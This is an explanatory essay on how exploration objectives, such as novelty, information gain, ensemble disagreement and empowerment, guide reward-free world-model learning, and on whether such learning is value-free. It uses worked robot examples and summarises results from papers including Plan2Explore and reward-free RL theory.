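# Exploration Drives in Reward-Free World-Model Learning

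## What reward-free learning means, and the argument that it is not value-free

In reward-free learning, an artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to predict how its surroundings behave before anyone gives it a task. The agent learns a world model, which predicts what it will observe next, usually given the action it takes. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace world models to an early control system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a module separate from the controller learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. They also note that the term "world model" is now used more broadly. In model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error with the help of a predictive model, the term often covers both a model of how states change and a predictor of reward. Elsewhere it covers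 almost any learned simulator.

Reward-free learning is attractive because a model of how doors and drawers behave can be reused for many tasks, whereas an agent that has practised one task tends to learn little else. But something has to determine which doors and drawers the agent tries while it learns. In many systems, this is an exploration drive, a standing rule that makes the agent prefer actions for their novelty, surprise, information or control. So learning without a task may not be value-free.

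### A robot in an unfamiliar room

A wheeled robot with one arm is in a room it has never seen, with a closed door, a drawer and a blank wall. At each step, the robot receives an observation (a camera image) and takes an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy as a mapping from the interaction history and the task to a probability distribution over actions. The world model is a separate object, p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of the next observation o given the history h and the action a.

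Engineers train the model with a predictive loss, which scores its predictions against what the robot then observed. In the standard form that Zhu gives, training adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the sum of log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) over every recorded step in a dataset. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the door swinging open after a push. If the door swings open, the loss for that step is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. If it sticks, the loss is about 3.3 bits, and training adjusts the parameters to make sticking more probable. The sum covers only recorded data, so it has no term for the drawer that the robot has not opened or for what the robot should do next.

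If a robot spends its first hour facing the wall, each frame resembles the one before, so the loss falls almost to zero, yet the resulting model is useless for the drawer. An engineer could turn the loss into a rule for action, but would still have to choose which rule, since the same loss is compatible with opposite ones. The robot stays at the wall if the rule is to go where predictions have been best, and heads for the door if the rule is to go where they have been worst.

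Designers of such systems separate training the world model from choosing what to explore. Latyshev and Panov (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, assign one loss to the world model, another to the exploration policy and a third to the task policy. They class the training of the world model as supervised learning because the data collected by the policies already contains the right answers. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 exploration objectives inside the same agent design. They block each objective's training gradients (the signals that adjust a network's parameters) from reaching the world model, so during exploration the objective affects the model only through the experience it leads the agent to collect.

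### The model first, the reward later

A task reward, also called an extrinsic reward, is a number from outside the agent that measures how well it is doing at a task. For example, a robot might get 1 when it puts a cup in the drawer and 0 otherwise. An intrinsic reward is a number the agent computes from its own predictions or memory, and it can steer the policy when no task reward exists.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual scheme as two short algorithms. In the first, the agent, Plan2Explore, collects a few random episodes and then repeats a cycle. It trains the world model and a small group of one-step predictors on all the data so far. Next, it uses trajectories generated by the world model to train an exploration policy to reach places where the predictors disagree. Then it runs that policy in the real environment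 and adds the results to the data. This first algorithm involves no task. The second starts when someone supplies a reward function. The agent learns to predict that reward for its stored sequences and trains a task policy inside the model, with few or no further trials in the real environment.

The theoretical version of the scheme is stricter. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) defines a setting in which the agent collects a number of episodes without any reward and then loses access to the environment. From the stored data alone, it must compute a near-optimal policy for whatever reward function comes next, even one that an adversary designs. Jin and colleagues prove that this is possible, but it requires more data. With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and a tolerated error of ε, learning for one reward function known in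 advance takes on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes, while preparing for all reward functions takes at least on the order of S²AH²/ε². For a room with 500 distinguishable states, that is roughly 500 times as many episodes in the worst case, ignoring constants and logarithms. A robot that knows its task needs fewer episodes because it can ignore the parts of the room that don't affect that task.

### Three meanings of "value-free"

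Calling such a robot "value-free" can mean that it has no task reward, so nobody has specified that a cup in the drawer is good. It can also mean that there is no reward signal of any kind, so training does not push the policy to increase any number. Or it can mean that there is no preference among outcomes, so the process that picks actions does not favour ending up at the door over the wall.

These three senses are easy to confuse, but a robot can be value-free in one and not in another. Suppose an engineer hard-codes the robot to roll towards whichever floor tile it has visited least. The robot then computes no reward and learns no policy, yet it favours new tiles over old ones. A robot that chooses every action at random comes closest to being value-free in all three senses.

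Engineers use "reward-free" to mean only that there is no task reward. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, a benchmark for this kind of training, call the first phase "reward-free pre-training" but explain that the quality of exploration depends on "the intrinsic reward that the agent sets for itself". *Behavior From the Void* (2021) addresses reward-free pre-training and describes its major contribution as a practical intrinsic reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward-Free Exploration with General Function Approximation* (2024) has agents explore "without the reward", which refers to the task reward, since the methods it compares all supply intrinsic rewards. The survey *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states explicitly that what the agent lacks during pretraining is access to extrinsic rewards.

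Theorists also describe exploration in terms of rewards. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) defines an "exploration-driven reward function" in its exploration phase. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues creates a reward for each state in turn, equal to 1 for reaching that state at a given step and 0 otherwise.

Perhaps the clearest case is a simulated car. *InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) has "reward-free" in its subtitle and states that no task reward is computed, stored or used during pretraining. But in that phase Khanzada and Kwon train both an exploration policy and a value function on the discounted sum of intrinsic reward over the coming steps, so the car does have a reward signal. A value function estimates how much reward an agent will collect from a given state onwards, and "value" here has no moral meaning.

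Engineers withhold the task reward to test whether a model transfers to tasks it was not trained on, and this is the right condition for that test. But the absence of a task reward does not show that nothing in the system favours one outcome over another.

### The argument in steps

The argument against that inference can be reconstructed in five steps. Its premises are scattered across the literature on exploration, and the numbering is not taken from any author.

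1. A predictive loss does not choose actions.
2. An agent that gathers its own data must choose its actions by some rule.
3. In a rich world, rules that do not aim at information gather too little of it to produce a good world model.
4. A rule that aims at information ranks actions, and with them outcomes.
5. That ranking affects what the agent does, during learning or afterwards.

If all five hold, an agent that builds a good world model from its own experience has something that works like a preference among outcomes, even though nobody gave it a task.

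Step 1 is true almost by definition, with one exception. As Zhu points out, a single model can learn to predict both the next action and the next observation, and the joint distribution is then the product of a policy and a model of the action's consequences. Training with a predictive loss on recorded actions therefore does produce a model that can act, but it reproduces the behaviour of whoever made the recordings, so the values guiding its actions come from those people.

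Step 2 proves rather little because it is hard to deny. The rule may be random choice, a script or a person with a joystick. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a real robot arm collect data for up to eight hours at a stretch with no novelty score or other intrinsic reward. The arm still follows a rule. One model looks at the camera image and proposes a short task in words, such as moving a block onto a cube, and a second model tries to carry it out.

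The argument depends most on step 3, which is also the most contested step. In its favour, Jin and colleagues point out that a random walk can take exponential time to reach a far corner of an environment. If the robot needs 20 correct moves in a row to open the drawer, with two options at each move and every mistake sending it back to the start, random action succeeds about once in a million attempts. Evidence from robot training also shows that the breadth of the data matters. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports an experiment that trained the same kind of model on two datasets, both containing the same 200 expert demonstrations. One dataset added 1,000 episodes from an earlier version of a policy with wider coverage (a wider range of situations and actions), and the other added 1,000 from the final, narrower version. The wider data gave lower prediction error at every horizon on both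 tasks. However, neither version of the policy had an exploration drive, so the result supports the value of wide coverage but does not show how an agent should achieve it.

PlayWorld is the natural counterexample to step 3. Yin and colleagues describe exploration that maximally reduces the model's uncertainty as appealing in theory, but they found it difficult to run reliably on a real robot, so they varied the spoken-style instructions instead. With six hours of data each, the model that learned from robot play predicted missed grasps better than the one that learned from human demonstrations (a perceptual error of 0.066 against 0.080). A defender of step 3 could reply that the instructions vary because the engineers wanted diverse data, so the aim at information has moved from the robot's reward into the engineers' prompt. The strength of the counterexample therefore depends largely on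 whether step 3 concerns only the agent or also the people who set it up.

Another problem is that many objectives that had beaten random exploration in simulated bodies gave no benefit when Keller and colleagues tested them in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting. This does not refute step 3, since under step 3 aiming at information is necessary but need not be sufficient. But it does mean that some rules that aim at information are much more useful than others.

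The formal half of step 4 is easy, because an intrinsic reward assigns a number to each situation and action, and a policy that maximises that number ranks them. Whether this ranking amounts to a preference among outcomes is less clear, partly because it changes during training. In Plan2Explore, the reward for visiting a place shrinks once the model has trained on data from there, so the drawer may outrank the door only until the robot has opened the drawer a few times. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues is even harder to describe as preferring an outcome, because it learns policies for reaching each state and then samples uniformly among them. As a whole, it favours a full dataset rather than any particular condition of the room.

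Step 5 is trivially true of the learning phase, where the ranking determines how the robot moves. The dispute is over its claim about what happens afterwards. Sekar and colleagues replace the novelty reward with the task reward once exploration ends, which suggests that the novelty reward stops guiding behavior at that point. Khanzada and Kwon keep using the exploration policy. They first deploy it in a town the car has never seen, and later use it as the starting point for the task policy.

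The argument fails at step 2 for a passive learner, which has no part in choosing its data. A model that learns from internet video or recorded robot runs, as Video PreTraining, Genie and V-JEPA 2 largely do, takes no actions while learning from them, so it needs no rule for choosing actions. But other people's choices still shaped the data. Zhu notes that a model that predicts video without access to the actions behind it averages over whatever behaviour the recordings contain. Human demonstrations for robots cluster around success, which, according to Yin and colleagues, biases models towards predicting success even when the robot is about to fail. If the robot had learned about its room from recordings of a careful owner, it might have seen the drawer open a thousand times without ever seeing it jam.

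## Exploration objectives and what each tells an agent to seek

An exploration objective is the formula that produces an intrinsic reward. Many objectives give similar scores early in learning, when everything is unfamiliar. The scores diverge once the agent can predict some parts of the world and others have turned out to be random.

### Three objects and seven formulas

Suppose the robot's room also contains a screen and a lever, and opens onto a corridor. The screen shows one of eight pictures at random each time the robot looks. The lever moves up or down. One position turns a lamp on and the other turns it off, but the robot doesn't know which is which, and both arrangements are equally likely. The robot has driven along the corridor hundreds of times.

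The surprise of an observation is its predictive loss in bits. Each picture has a probability of 1/8, so every look at the screen gives −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of surprise. The robot has watched long enough to know that the pictures are equally likely, so it has nothing left to learn from the screen. The first movement of the lever gives 1 bit of surprise and reveals the wiring. Later movements give none, and neither does the corridor.

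**Prediction error** is one of the oldest objectives. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) traces it to work by Schmidhuber in 1991 and writes it as r = ‖θ(s, a) − s′‖, the distance between model θ's prediction for action a in state s and the state s′ that followed. For a model that outputs probabilities, the corresponding reward is the surprise, r = −log p(s′ | s, a). The agent therefore receives a reward of 3 bits every time it looks at the screen.

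**Visit-count novelty** gives the agent a reward of r = −log p(s), where p(s) is the share of past steps it spent in state s. Suppose the robot has taken 1,024 steps: 960 in the corridor, 32 at the screen and 32 beside the lever without touching it. It then receives 5 bits for a step at the screen or beside the lever, and about 0.1 for a step in the corridor. Counting works badly with camera images, because two images rarely match pixel for pixel. **Random network distillation** (RND) is a common substitute. Engineers freeze a neural network f with random weights and train a second network g to copy its output on everything the agent observes. The reward is g's error, r = ‖g(s) − f(s)‖², which is large for unfamiliar inputs and shrinks with repetition, much like the visit-count reward.

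**State entropy** measures how evenly a whole pattern of behaviour divides the agent's time among states. It is H(S) = −Σ P(s) log P(s), where P(s) is the long-run share of time spent in state s, and it is highest when the agent spends equal time in every state. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the average novelty reward under a fixed policy approaches this quantity, so in the long run a novelty-seeker also spreads its time evenly. Where the agent goes depends on what counts as a state. If the states are the three places, the robot should spend a third of its time at each. If every distinct camera view is a state, there are twelve: eight pictures on the screen, the lamp on and off, and the two ends of the corridor. An even spread then puts the robot in front of the screen two-thirds of the time.

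**Learning progress**, another of Schmidhuber's proposals, rewards the drop in the model's error after a training step, r = e(θₜ) − e(θₜ₊₁). Ideally the screen yields no reward, since no amount of training makes the next picture easier to predict. But the one-step version computes both errors on the same observation. After training on a picture of a boat, the model assigns boats slightly more probability, so its error on that picture falls and the screen can yield a small reward even though the model is no better at predicting the next picture.

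**Information gain** measures how much an observation should change the agent's beliefs about how the world works. If w stands for the unknown rules, the expected gain is

I(w; s′ | s, a) = H(s′ | s, a) − H(s′ | w, s, a).

H is entropy, or average surprise. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about what comes next, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the rules. The difference is 3 − 3 = 0 bits for the screen and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the untouched lever. Once the robot knows the lever's wiring, the difference for the lever is also 0.

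**Ensemble disagreement** is an affordable estimate of information gain for large neural networks. Engineers train K networks on the same data and use the variance of their predictions as the reward:

D(s, a) = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²,

where μₖ is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average prediction. If "lamp off" is 0 and "lamp on" is 1, five networks might predict 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the untouched lever, which gives a disagreement of 0.3. Once they have trained on enough lever movements, they agree and the reward disappears. At the screen, networks that minimise squared error all converge on the same blurred average of the eight pictures. That average never appears on the screen, but the networks agree on it, so the reward there is also 0.

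**Empowerment** rewards control. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) defines it as max I(S′; A | s), the most information that the agent's action can carry into the next state, maximised over ways of choosing actions. In the corridor, the robot can reliably go forwards or back, which gives 1 bit. At the screen, its actions don't affect the picture, which gives 0 bits. The lever also gives 0 bits until the robot knows the wiring, because both outcomes seem equally likely whether it chooses up or down. After that, the lever gives 1 bit.

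The table gives the per-step scores, in bits except for disagreement, which is a variance.

| Objective | Screen | Lever, wiring unknown | Lever, wiring known | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (surprise) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit-count novelty | 5 | 5 | about 5 | 0.1 |
| Learning progress (ideal) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
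| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### The noisy television trap

A robot that maximises prediction error collects 300 bits from 100 looks at the screen and only 1 bit from the lever. It therefore stays at the screen, and its model of everything else stops improving. Researchers call this the noisy television problem, after a television that shows static.

Bhaskara and Wang built a version of the trap in a 30-by-30 grid. In one half, each cell displays its own fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, which a model can learn. In the other half, each cell displays a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts on the border and takes 35,000 steps, after which its model is tested on its prediction error in the learnable half. A model that predicted mid-grey for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07. Agents rewarded for prediction error finished with an average error of 7.11, compared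 with 2.35 for agents that moved at random, so the rewarded agents had learned essentially nothing useful.

Some other objectives also did worse than random movement. Visit counts finished at 5.59 and one-step learning progress at 2.94. With the same formula, RND reached 2.22 when its input was the agent's position but 6.84 when it was the pixels. Random movement does unusually well here because the grid has no walls and a wandering agent soon drifts into the learnable half. The comparison therefore shows that a poor objective can be worse than none, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

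The result for learning progress conflicts with an earlier one. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano et al., 2020) placed an agent in a simulated 3D environment with other agents whose behaviour it had to predict. Its learning-progress reward, γ-Progress, directed the agent's attention to complex but learnable behaviour and produced better world models than RND or disagreement. The problem in the grid may therefore be the one-step estimate rather than the idea of rewarding progress.

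Information gain as defined avoids the trap, but an approximation of it may not. Mantiuk and colleagues tested an agent built on DreamerV3, which learns a latent state, or compressed summary, of what the agent observes. Calculating the expected information gain took too much computation, so they rewarded the agent for how far each new observation shifted its estimate of the current latent state. At the eight-picture screen, this substitute would give a reward of 3 bits at every look, because each look narrows eight equally likely pictures to one. The robot would learn which picture is showing but nothing new about the rules. In an environment with randomly moving walls, Mantiuk and colleagues' agent fixated on the walls and rarely reached the goal.

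The substitute only partly explains this, however. A simpler agent that calculated expected information gain from explicit counts repeatedly risked slipping into lava while it tried to predict its movement on ice. An agent needs many samples to learn the odds of a random process, and until then, even a correct calculation of information gain gives it a reason to go back.

### Plan2Explore step by step

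Plan2Explore remains a standard design for exploring with a world model, and newer methods still use it as a baseline. Each round of its exploration phase has three training steps, after which the agent acts in the real environment and adds the results to its data:

1. Train the world model. An encoder compresses each 64-by-64 image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A recurrent network combines embeddings and actions into a latent state and learns to predict the next one.
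2. Train the ensemble. Five small networks learn to predict the next embedding from the latent state and the action. They start from different random weights and receive the data in different orders, so their predictions differ where data is scarce.
3. Train the exploring policy in imagination. The world model generates sequences of latent states without moving the robot or drawing any images. The reward at each imagined step is the ensemble's disagreement, and the policy learns to maximise the total over future steps.

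The third step is the main difference from earlier curiosity methods, which calculated novelty only after the agent had reached a place and so drew it back to places that were no longer novel. A policy trained in imagination can head for a drawer that the robot has never opened, because the five networks' predictions of what is inside already differ.

Sekar and colleagues derive the disagreement reward from information gain, which is total uncertainty minus irreducible uncertainty. They replace the full range of possible rules w with the K networks in the ensemble, each weighted 1/K. Each network's prediction is a bell curve centred on μₖ, and all the curves have the same fixed width. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width, so the irreducible term H(h′ | w, s, a), where h′ is the next embedding, is the same for every action, and the policy can ignore it. The remaining term,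 total uncertainty, is the entropy of the K curves mixed together, which rises as the networks disagree and their curves spread apart. This entropy has no convenient exact formula, so Sekar and colleagues use the variance of the centres instead, which gives D(s, a).

The derivation also shows where the approximation can fail. Because the width is fixed, the ensemble's disagreement reflects only what it has yet to learn about average outcomes. If a lamp flickers at random around a steady average brightness, the agent gets no reward for learning how widely the brightness varies once the networks agree on the average. The screen's reward also reaches zero only after the networks have seen it enough times to predict the same blurred picture, so a robot may waste some time there early on.

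Sekar and colleagues tested the design on 20 simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a two-legged figure walk. After 3.5 million steps of exploration and no practice on the tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 564, compared with 489 for exploration by prediction error and 342 for random action. Dreamer, an agent that received the task reward throughout, averaged 695. On one task, in which a cheetah-like body must run, Plan2Explore scored 784 and random exploration scored less than 1.

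Results varied considerably across tasks. Random action beat Plan2Explore on four of the 20 tasks, and prediction error beat it on eight. These environments contain nothing like the random screen that would distract an agent seeking prediction error, which helps explain the second figure. In a separate test on eight tasks, each agent received a small amount of task practice after exploring. Plan2Explore averaged 644, while a version that could plan only one step beyond its past experience averaged 259, which supports the emphasis on imagined exploration. Sekar and colleagues also took the data that Dreamer had collected while learning to run forwards and used it to train policies for running backwards and for flipping. These policies did about as badly as those trained on random data.

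### Refinements from 2026

Curiosity-Critic returns to prediction error and subtracts the part that no training will remove. Bhaskara and Wang begin with the total improvement in the model's error on every transition the agent has visited, summed over the whole of training. Most terms cancel, because the error after one update is also the error before the next. For each visit, what remains is the error at the time minus the error at the end of training. The agent can't know that final error in advance, so a second network, the critic φ, learns to estimate it:

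r = e(θₜ) − φ(s, a).

At the screen, the error is 3 bits and the critic's estimate approaches that value, so the reward falls to zero. If φ is always 0, the formula becomes prediction error, and if φ is the error after a single update, it becomes learning progress. The critic can learn quickly because predicting the size of the error is easier than predicting the picture. In the grid experiment, its estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true value by step 400. The agent's final error was 1.86, lower than with any other objective in the comparison and close to the 1.74 of an agent that knew the true noise level.

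Bhaskara and Wang left ensembles out of the comparison because they wanted to test rewards that need only one world model. The result therefore doesn't show that Curiosity-Critic explores better than ensemble disagreement, although it needs less compute. The critic estimates the lowest error that this particular world model can reach, so a robot with a small network would avoid anything too complicated for that network, even if a larger one could learn it.

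Conditional information gain addresses a problem with planning in imagination. The ensemble doesn't learn during an imagined sequence, so a robot that imagines moving the lever 15 times receives the full reward 15 times, although the first movement would tell it everything. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, start from the information that a whole sequence would provide and split it by the chain rule:

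I(w; s₁, …, s_T | D) = Σₜ I(w; sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, D),

where D is all the data so far. Each step now counts only for what it adds to the data and to the earlier steps of the same plan, so the lever earns 1 bit and then nothing. Because the exact quantity is too expensive for deep networks, the reward that Joseph and colleagues use is

rₜ = log(disagreement at step t + noise − the part that earlier steps already explain).

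They find the last term by checking whether the networks disagree in the same way at different steps. If the networks that predict "on" for one lever also predict "on" for a second, moving both earns little more than moving one.

Joseph and colleagues compared this reward with six others on 12 tasks, some with added random noise, and it had the highest overall score. In a maze of connected rooms, it solved the task about ten times as often as Plan2Explore's reward, which used the same ensemble. But in a maze with obstructed paths, APT, the state-entropy method from *Behavior From the Void*, succeeded about twice as often as conditional information gain. When they added noise to that maze and two similar tasks, only conditional information gain and Plan2Explore kept succeeding at a meaningful rate, while the success rates of APT, RND and prediction error fell to almost zero. All the tests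 used short imagined plans of about 15 steps, and the computation the method needs rises steeply with longer plans.

The third refinement has the most interesting label. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, describe their objective as "preference-free". It comes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy. This quantity normally includes a term for the observations the agent prefers. Furutanpey and Dustdar treat all observations as equally preferred, which removes that term, and add a penalty for randomness:

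U(s, a) = I(w; s′ | s, a) − λ H(s′ | w, s, a).

With λ at 0.5, the weight Furutanpey and Dustdar use in their experiments, the untouched lever scores 1, the corridor 0 and the screen −1.5. Once the robot has learned the wiring, it should avoid the screen and treat the lever and the corridor as equally good. The robot has no preferred observation in the active inference sense, but its objective still ranks predictable places above random ones. An objective that only minimised surprise would run into the dark room problem, where the agent settles wherever nothing happens. Furutanpey and Dustdar avoid this during learning by rewarding information first.

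They tested a simplified version on two 10-by-10 grids, one where the agent could catch randomly moving butterflies and one where it could find the exit of a maze. With the new method, the agent caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, against 2.29 for random movement, and at its best found the exit in 79% of episodes. But an agent using RND caught nearly as many butterflies (3.26) and at its best found the exit in every episode. The new method's disagreement signal also shrank to around one ten-millionth, so almost all of the reward for learning came from a visit count. The experiments therefore offer little evidence that the theoretical objective works better than ordinary novelty.

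### No objective is best everywhere

The largest of the recent simulation studies suggests that the best objective depends on how success is measured. In 2025, Gruaz and colleagues generated 135 classes of small environments made of rooms and corridors, and gave each simulated agent one of six intrinsic rewards. They measured how quickly an agent discovered every state, how accurate its model became, and how evenly it visited the states. Information gain was best on average for discovery and accuracy, while novelty was best for even visiting.

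The environment's layout could reverse these rankings. Some environments had a "sink", a room that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Agents seeking information gain tried every available action and kept falling into the sink, so novelty-seekers discovered the rest of the environment faster. In heavily branching mazes, novelty-seekers did badly because they headed for rarely visited states and missed side passages. Surprise-seekers eventually spent much of their time in rooms where actions had random results, as expected from the noisy television problem. Agents seeking empowerment barely explored, because they treated actions in unknown rooms as having unpredictable effects. When Gruaz and colleagues gave these agents a correct model of the environment, they spent most of their time in the room with the most exits.

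An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on all three measures. This result is useful, but it comes from agents with perfect memory in environments of around 100 distinct states. A robot with a camera has to learn what counts as a state, which can make novelty a less reliable objective. In the DreamerV3 agent that Mantiuk and colleagues tested, the latent representation kept changing during training, so familiar places still registered as new. The novelty-seeking agent could therefore collect reward without going anywhere, and its observations were the least varied of all the agents they compared.

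Mantiuk and colleagues also measured how often agents died while exploring. In their grid of ice and lava, the count-based agent that sought information gain discovered the most states but died often. The one that sought empowerment never died, because it never left its starting position. An agent that sought the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death. Whether the combined reward is better than information gain alone depends on how much a death matters, which can't be determined from the simulation.

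An engineer who writes an exploration objective decides what the agent will seek, and even a change of sign can alter that. Some systems trained on logged data subtract ensemble disagreement, which makes the agent prefer familiar states to unfamiliar ones. The choice between two similar objectives can also affect where an agent spends its time long after it has learned its surroundings. Gruaz and colleagues found that surprise and information gain had a correlation of 0.87 or more along the path of an agent that was moving at random and still learning. Yet agents that maximised surprise settled in the random room, while agents that maximised information gain wandered almost aimlessly once they had little left to learn.

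## Whether an agent that gathers its own data needs an exploration drive

According to step 3 of the argument, an agent in a rich world won't gather enough information to build a good world model unless it seeks it out. If this is wrong, an engineer can leave out the exploration objective and let the robot push, pull and roll at random until its model is good enough.

### The combination lock

The standard example in favour of step 3 is the combination lock, which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons. The drawer that needs 20 correct moves in a row, and that random action opens about once in a million attempts, is such a lock. Suppose each move is a choice between two buttons, and a wrong press ends the attempt. A robot that remembers its mistakes guesses at each new move and is wrong half the time, so on average it fails 10 times and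 opens the drawer on the 11th attempt. It never needs more than 21 attempts.

Random action also produces lopsided data for the world model. In 10,000 random attempts, about 5,000 reach the second stage, about 10 reach the eleventh, and probably none reaches the sixteenth. The model's average predictive loss would still be low, because nearly all the recorded steps come from the first few stages.

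*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the exponential growth to a lack of adaptation. An algorithm that does not adjust its exploration to what it has found must guess the whole sequence at once. Optimistic algorithms, which treat uncertain actions as if they will yield high reward, avoid this problem. The reward they lose while learning grows only polynomially with the number of stages.

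The robot must plan ahead as well as remember its mistakes. Once it has learned the first ten stages, it can learn nothing more from pressing either button at stage one. If it values only the information from its next press, it has no reason to choose the correct button, and it gets back to stage eleven by luck about once in 1,000 attempts. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of exploration "myopic" and contrasts it with deep exploration, in which an agent takes a series of uninformative actions because they lead somewhere informative. This is why Plan2Explore did so much better when it could imagine several steps ahead.

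*Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (Henaff, 2019) gives a general procedure for deep exploration. The agent keeps a set of candidate world models that fit its data and looks for the policy for which their predictions differ most. If two models predict different outcomes for a policy, at least one of them must be wrong, so running the policy in the real environment exposes an error. In the idealised version, each round shrinks the set of candidates by a constant factor. The number of episodes is then polynomial in the episode length, the number of actions and a measure of the environment's complexity, however many states there are. The proof assumes that the true model is among the candidates and that the agent plans perfectly.

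A task reward doesn't remove the difficulty. *ReversedQ* (2026) tests learning algorithms on a version with two locks, one ending in a reward of 0.25 and the other in a reward of 1. An agent that solves the lower-reward lock first can settle for it and never solve the other.

But the combination lock is a worst case, because every mistake erases all the robot's progress. If a wrong press left the robot at the same stage, random pressing would open the drawer after 40 presses on average. If a wrong press sent it back one stage, the average would be 420. The exponential number of presses therefore comes from the resets, not the length of the sequence. Mistakes with many objects in a room set the robot back less, since a robot that fumbles a drawer handle can usually try again from where it is. Step 3 is strongest where a single error is hard to undo, as when a robot stacks crockery.

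### Preparing for every possible reward

The combination lock shows that random action can fail, but it doesn't show that an agent can prepare efficiently for tasks that nobody has specified. Jin and colleagues' proof that it can, for environments with a finite number of states, rests on a method with five steps:

1. Invent a reward. Choose one state and one step of the episode, and set the reward to 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise.
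2. Learn to get there. Run an existing learning algorithm, EULER, on the invented reward for a fixed number of episodes and keep all the policies it produces. Change each policy so that it chooses at random among all the actions once it arrives.
3. Repeat this for every state and every step. For a room with 500 distinguishable states and episodes of 20 steps, that makes 10,000 invented rewards.
4. Collect the data. For each new episode, pick one of the stored policies at random, run it and record what happens.
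5. Plan. Use the recorded transitions to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state. When someone supplies a real reward, compute a policy from these estimates.

Some states may be almost impossible to reach whatever the agent does, and no method could collect much data there. Jin and colleagues therefore call a state δ-significant if at least one policy reaches it with a probability of δ or more, and they guarantee coverage only for these states. They set δ to ε/(2SH²), where ε is the tolerated error, S the number of states and H the number of steps. There are S × H combinations of state and step. Any policy reaches a neglected one with a probability below δ and loses at most H in reward there, so neglecting them lowers the expected reward by at most SH × δ × H = ε/2.

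This definition depends on what the best policy could reach, so the last stage of the combination lock is significant. A robot that knows the combination always reaches it, although random action almost never does. The data is guaranteed to contain each action in each significant state at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy could produce it, where A is the number of actions. The lock has 22 states, including one for failure and one for success, so the correct final press appears on average in at least one of every 1,760 recorded attempts, compared with one in a million under random action.

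The method needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms, which matches the theoretical minimum except in the dependence on H. The factor S² appears because an agent preparing for any reward must estimate the probability of every state an action could lead to, whereas an agent that knows the reward in advance needs to estimate only how much reward each action leads to on average. Jin and colleagues construct an environment with many junctions, each leading to many possible endpoints, in which the agent cannot avoid estimating these probabilities. The agent needs fewer episodes when it has fewer reward functions to prepare for. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one algorithm that prepares for N reward functions needs a number of episodes that grows with S and log N instead of S².

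Later algorithms still aim to gather information, but without inventing a separate reward for each state. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) directly reduces the error in the agent's estimate of how well any policy would do under any reward. Using a bonus of 1/n for an action the agent has tried n times, instead of the usual 1/√n, brought a further improvement. For larger environments, *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* uses an exploration reward equal to a measure of uncertainty divided by the episode length.

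These theorems give step 3 only limited support. They show that rules aimed at gathering information are sufficient, and the combination lock shows that random action sometimes isn't, but neither result shows that such rules are necessary. The planning step of Jin and colleagues' method needs data with good coverage, and the same mathematics applies if that data is collected by a person controlling the agent.

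### The case from early learning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, bases his case for a curiosity drive on how a mind begins to learn. In his picture of the brain, as described in an Asterisk essay, a learning subsystem (mainly the cortex and related structures) starts out knowing almost nothing and builds a model of the world. A steering subsystem (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem) is largely fixed from birth and supplies the rewards, including those for play and exploration. Byrnes expects an AI built along similar lines to need a steering subsystem too.

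Byrnes's argument, which he last revised in January 2026, is about bootstrapping. An AI that has just started learning doesn't know that information is useful, or even what its actions do, so it needs a built-in drive towards experiences worth having. A knowledgeable AI that is trying to invent a better solar cell would probably need no built-in curiosity, because it would have learned from experience that looking for new information helps with inventions. Seeking information because it helps with another goal is called instrumental information-seeking. Byrnes thinks that engineers could probably switch the built-in drive off later.

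Byrnes also doubts that curiosity would be enough. An AI with an undirected drive might spend forever finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. Or it might simulate Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off according to a simple fixed rule but produce endlessly complicated patterns. In either case, it could learn a great deal while ignoring people and technology. He therefore suggests adding a drive to attend to things like human activity and language. He points to evidence that the brainstem directs newborns' attention to faces and speech. For an AI, he suggests that a reasonably accurate human-speech classifier would be enough.

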